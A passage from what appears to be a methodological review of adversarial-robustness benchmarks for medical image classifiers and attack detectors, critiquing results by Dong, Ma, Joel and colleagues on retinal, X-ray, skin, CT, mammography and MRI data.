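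The absolute figures are less encouraging, because at 8/255 every model in the table would score below a program that ignores the image and always names the more common class. On a two-class task, that program is right at least half the time, and no attack can change its answer. It would also beat all the two-class retinal models, the best of which, trained with MART, kept 49.2% under AutoAttack and had only 55.0% on clean images. A benchmark should include this program as an entry, because a defence that scores below it has no practical value at that perturbation budget.

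On the two-class retinal task, ordinary training reached 71.3% accuracy on clean images and the five defences reached between 55.0% and 62.5%, a loss of 9 to 16 points, though Dong and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy slight. On skin images, HAT was more accurate than ordinary training even when the images were clean.

The ranking of defences also depends on the network. The next table shows results for grading retinas into four classes under AutoAttack at 8/255. Wide-ResNet is the largest of the three networks and MobileNetV2 is the smallest.

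| Training | ResNet-18, clean | Attacked | Wide-ResNet, clean | Attacked | MobileNetV2, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAT | 50.0% | 0.0% | 63.7% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| PGD-AT | 46.7% | 28.3% | 57.9% | 41.5% | 44.9% | 24.2% |
| TRADES | 44.6% | 12.5% | 58.5% | 42.8% | 43.6% | 25.0% |
| MART | 42.5% | 36.7% | 56.6% | 40.3% | 40.8% | 26.8% |
| MPAdvT | 47.3% | 29.8% | 59.2% | 43.7% | 45.6% | 27.0% |
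| HAT | 46.7% | 1.7% | 61.2% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 27.5% |

Dong and colleagues conclude from the ResNet-18 results that PGD-AT and MART withstand attacks better than TRADES and HAT. On Wide-ResNet, HAT ranks first among the defences and MART last, but the differences are small. Training uses 960 images and leaves 240 for testing, so each accuracy has a standard error of about three points, and the order on Wide-ResNet may well be chance. HAT's collapse on ResNet-18 is far too large to be sampling error. It may reflect a poor choice of settings for that network, and repeated training runs would show whether it is typical.

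The same case shows why the choice of attack matters. ResNet-18 with HAT kept 11.3% accuracy under PGD, 7.9% under C&W, 6.3% under Square Attack and 1.7% under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the model's accuracy under attack almost sevenfold. Square Attack also lowered accuracy more than PGD and C&W did, which is a warning sign of gradient masking.

This sign appears even without a defence. On two-class retinal images with a budget of 1/255, Square Attack reduced the ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to 13.3%, while PGD reduced it to 21.3%. Poor PGD settings are the more likely explanation here, because each step was 1/255, as large as the whole budget, as in the transfer tests by Bortsova and colleagues.

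AutoAttack doesn't always give the lowest accuracy either. On the four-class retinal task, the PGD-AT model kept 28.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 27.9% under C&W, a difference of one image. The benchmark should count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack, which might lower the result further. It should also document how it adapts AutoAttack to tasks with two to four classes, since the standard version needs ten. Dong and colleagues don't explain this in their settings.

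A full test takes time. Attacking the retinal images took 22.6 seconds with PGD and 738.6 seconds with AutoAttack, about 33 times as long. Each round of adversarial training took three to four times as long as a round of ordinary training for classifiers, and about ten times as long for models that outline lesions or lungs.

### Other medical tasks

On some tasks the defence seems to do little harm to performance on clean images. Dong and colleagues trained networks on 8,000 chest X-rays with up to 14 findings each. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 71.0% on clean images and 23.3% under PGD at 1/255. With PGD-AT, the figures were 71.4% and 67.1% at a training budget of 8/255, and 73.6% and 65.9% at 4/255. The researchers suggest that small perturbations act as extra training images, which would help most when data are scarce. It is not known whether the gain would hold on all 112,120 images.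 At a test budget of 8/255 the AUC fell to 35.5% or lower, which is worse than guessing.

Models that outline lungs in X-rays kept more of their performance. Under PGD at 8/255 aimed at the overlap score, the ordinary model's Dice coefficient fell from 0.988 to 0.246, while the hardened model's fell from 0.981 to 0.860. On skin lesions, the ordinary model's fell from 0.883 to 0.140 and the hardened model's from 0.867 to 0.694. These tests and the multi-label X-ray test used only PGD, so a stronger attack could lower the results.

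Dong and colleagues also hardened a version of CLIP for chest X-rays and tested it on collections it had not been trained on. On CheXpert, the best variant had an AUC of 0.866 on clean images and 0.694 under PGD. On PadChest, its AUC was 0.627 on clean images and 0.505 under PGD, which is close to guessing. Their table doesn't include an unhardened version, so it doesn't show how much the defence raised the AUC under attack or lowered it on clean images.

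They argue that a medical benchmark should include attacks tailored to each defence, but their own benchmark uses the same list of attacks for every defence. Its figures are best read as upper bounds on robustness, because nobody has yet tried hard to lower them.

### A detector has to leave clean scans alone

A detector gives each scan a suspicion score but doesn't correct the diagnosis. The system rejects scans that score above a threshold, usually so that a person can read them. The detector's two error rates are the share of attacked scans it misses and the share of clean scans it rejects (the false-alarm rate).

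The false-alarm rate matters so much because attacks are presumably rare. If an attacker has altered 10 of a hospital's 10,000 scans, a detector that catches 99% of attacked scans and rejects 1% of clean ones will catch about 10 attacks and raise about 100 false alarms. About ten out of eleven alarms would therefore waste a radiologist's time. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms.

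A benchmark should fix the false-alarm rate, for example at 1%, and report how many attacks the detector catches at that rate. Many papers instead report the AUC, which averages over all thresholds and can be high even when the detector is useless at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose a detector rates 2% of clean scans as more suspicious than every attacked scan, and the other 98% as less suspicious than every attacked scan. Its AUC is 0.98, but a threshold that rejects only 1% of clean scans catches no attacks.

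### Detection on retinas, X-rays and skin

Ma and colleagues tested four detectors on images attacked with FGSM, BIM, PGD and C&W. All four detectors use the diagnostic network's internal features. Kernel density measures how close an image lies to training images of the same class, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the distances to its nearest neighbours are spread. The other two are standard classifiers trained on these features, either as they are or rounded to a few levels. The table gives the range of AUCs over the four attacks.

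| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 99.29–100% | 100% |
| LID | 94.20–99.63% | 78.40–96.92% | 64.83–95.90% |
| Deep features | 99.97–100% | 99.97–100% | 98.65–99.78% |
| Rounded deep features | 98.87–99.95% | 87.63–99.16% | 86.53–95.45% |

Detectors that use kernel density or deep features identify adversarial medical images almost perfectly. Ma and colleagues explain that the attacks shift the network's attention from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the image, which leaves obvious traces in the network's internal values. They found detection much harder on everyday photographs.

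LID and the rounded features had their lowest AUCs on FGSM for all three kinds of image, although FGSM did the least damage to the diagnostic model. An attack's rank against classifiers is therefore a poor predictor of how well it evades a detector.

The skin results are reported to more decimal places than a test set of 107 images can support. A false-alarm rate of 1% corresponds to about one image, so the experiment couldn't measure detection at that rate with any accuracy.

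A detector needs to work on unfamiliar attacks, since a hospital can't know which attack to expect. Ma and colleagues also trained detectors on one attack and tested them on the other three, with an AUC of 100% every time. But they trained and tested these detectors on altered versions of the same patients' images, from both the training and the test subset, so the detectors may have recognised clean images they had seen before. On skin images, the deep-feature detector scored lower against attacks it had trained on (98.65–99.78%), which is what one would expect if the overlap inflated the transfer results. A fair test would use new patients as well as a new attack.

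### Detection on cancer images

Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, compared five detectors on CT scans of lung nodules, mammograms and brain MRI. They trained the detectors on BIM images and tested them on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Against PGD with ε = 0.004, or about 1/255, three of the detectors had these accuracies:

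| Detector | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 80.5% |
| Random forest on deep features | 90.6% | 67.1% | 86.9% |

A detector's accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked scans doesn't distinguish missed attacks from false alarms, but another reported result makes it possible to estimate both for ResNet-50 on MRI. The diagnostic model was 92.4% accurate on clean MRI scans. With the detector in front of it, and with wrongly rejected clean scans counted as errors, its accuracy was 74.07%. If the detector caught every attack and rejected about 20% of clean scans, diagnostic accuracy would be 0.80 × 92.4%, or roughly 74%, and the detector's own accuracy would be 90%. Both figures match the reported results, so the detector probably rejected about one clean MRI scan in five, which is too many for a hospital to accept.

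Larger perturbations were easier to detect with every method. Small ones often went undetected, and a detector trained on very small perturbations learned poorly because the altered images differed too little from the originals. Joel and colleagues find this reassuring, since a perturbation must reach a certain size to do harm. But the perturbations useful to an attacker are those large enough to fool the diagnostic model and too small for the detector to catch.

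They then compared detection with adversarial training on an equal mix of clean images and BIM images:

| Method | CT | Mammography | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.58% | 50.18% | 50.00% |
| Detector | 75.63% | 76.43% | 74.07% |
| Adversarial training | 75.76% | 66.61% | 87.88% |
| Both | 77.59% | 70.36% | 79.99% |

The accuracies reported for the detector and the hardened model cover different sets of scans, although Joel and colleagues conclude that the two methods are comparably effective. On CT, the detector rejected nearly all the attacked scans, so its 75.63% accuracy applies only to the clean half. The system diagnosed only about 38% of all submitted scans correctly and sent half to a person. The hardened model diagnosed every scan and got 75.76% right. Which method is better depends on how many attacks the hospital expects and how many scans its radiologists can reread.

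The row without a defence also has a flaw. On CT, the undefended model scored 75.4% on clean scans and 25.6% under PGD, which add up to 101%. The sums for mammography and MRI are also close to 100%. This happens when an attack reverses nearly every answer, including the wrong ones, probably because it used the model's own prediction instead of the correct label. Scans that the model initially misread then count as correct under attack. A scan is robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed change, including no change, so robust accuracy was close to zero.

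The published average for the hardened models combines clean and attacked images, so we can't tell how much hardening reduced accuracy on clean images. The description also suggests that every method was tested on the same attacked images, computed on the original model. For the hardened models, that would be a transfer attack, and attacking them directly would probably have lowered their accuracy further.

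### An attacker who knows about the detector

Ma and colleagues attacked only the diagnostic model, and Joel and colleagues' methods don't describe any attack on the detector either. Both studies therefore measure how well detectors catch attackers who don't know the detectors exist. This assumption favours the detectors, since Carlini and Wagner had shown in 2017 that attackers could bypass ten detection methods. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks confined to diseased regions might fool both the diagnostic model and the detector.

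A benchmark should treat the diagnostic model and the detector as one system. An attack succeeds only if the model misdiagnoses the scan and the detector fails to flag it. The organisers should set the detector's threshold beforehand, using clean scans. The fixed and adaptive tests then work as they do for any other defence, with the adaptive attack targeting both the model and the detector.

The results also need a range of budgets. Here is an invented example with a single attack:

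| Size of change | Diagnosis wrong | Share of those that the detector misses | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| 1/255 | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| 2/255 | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

At least 30% of attacks get through with a budget of 2/255, because that budget also allows changes of 1/255. Testing only at 2/255 would suggest a rate below 10%. The true rate may be higher than 30%, since the attacker can choose a different size of change for each scan.
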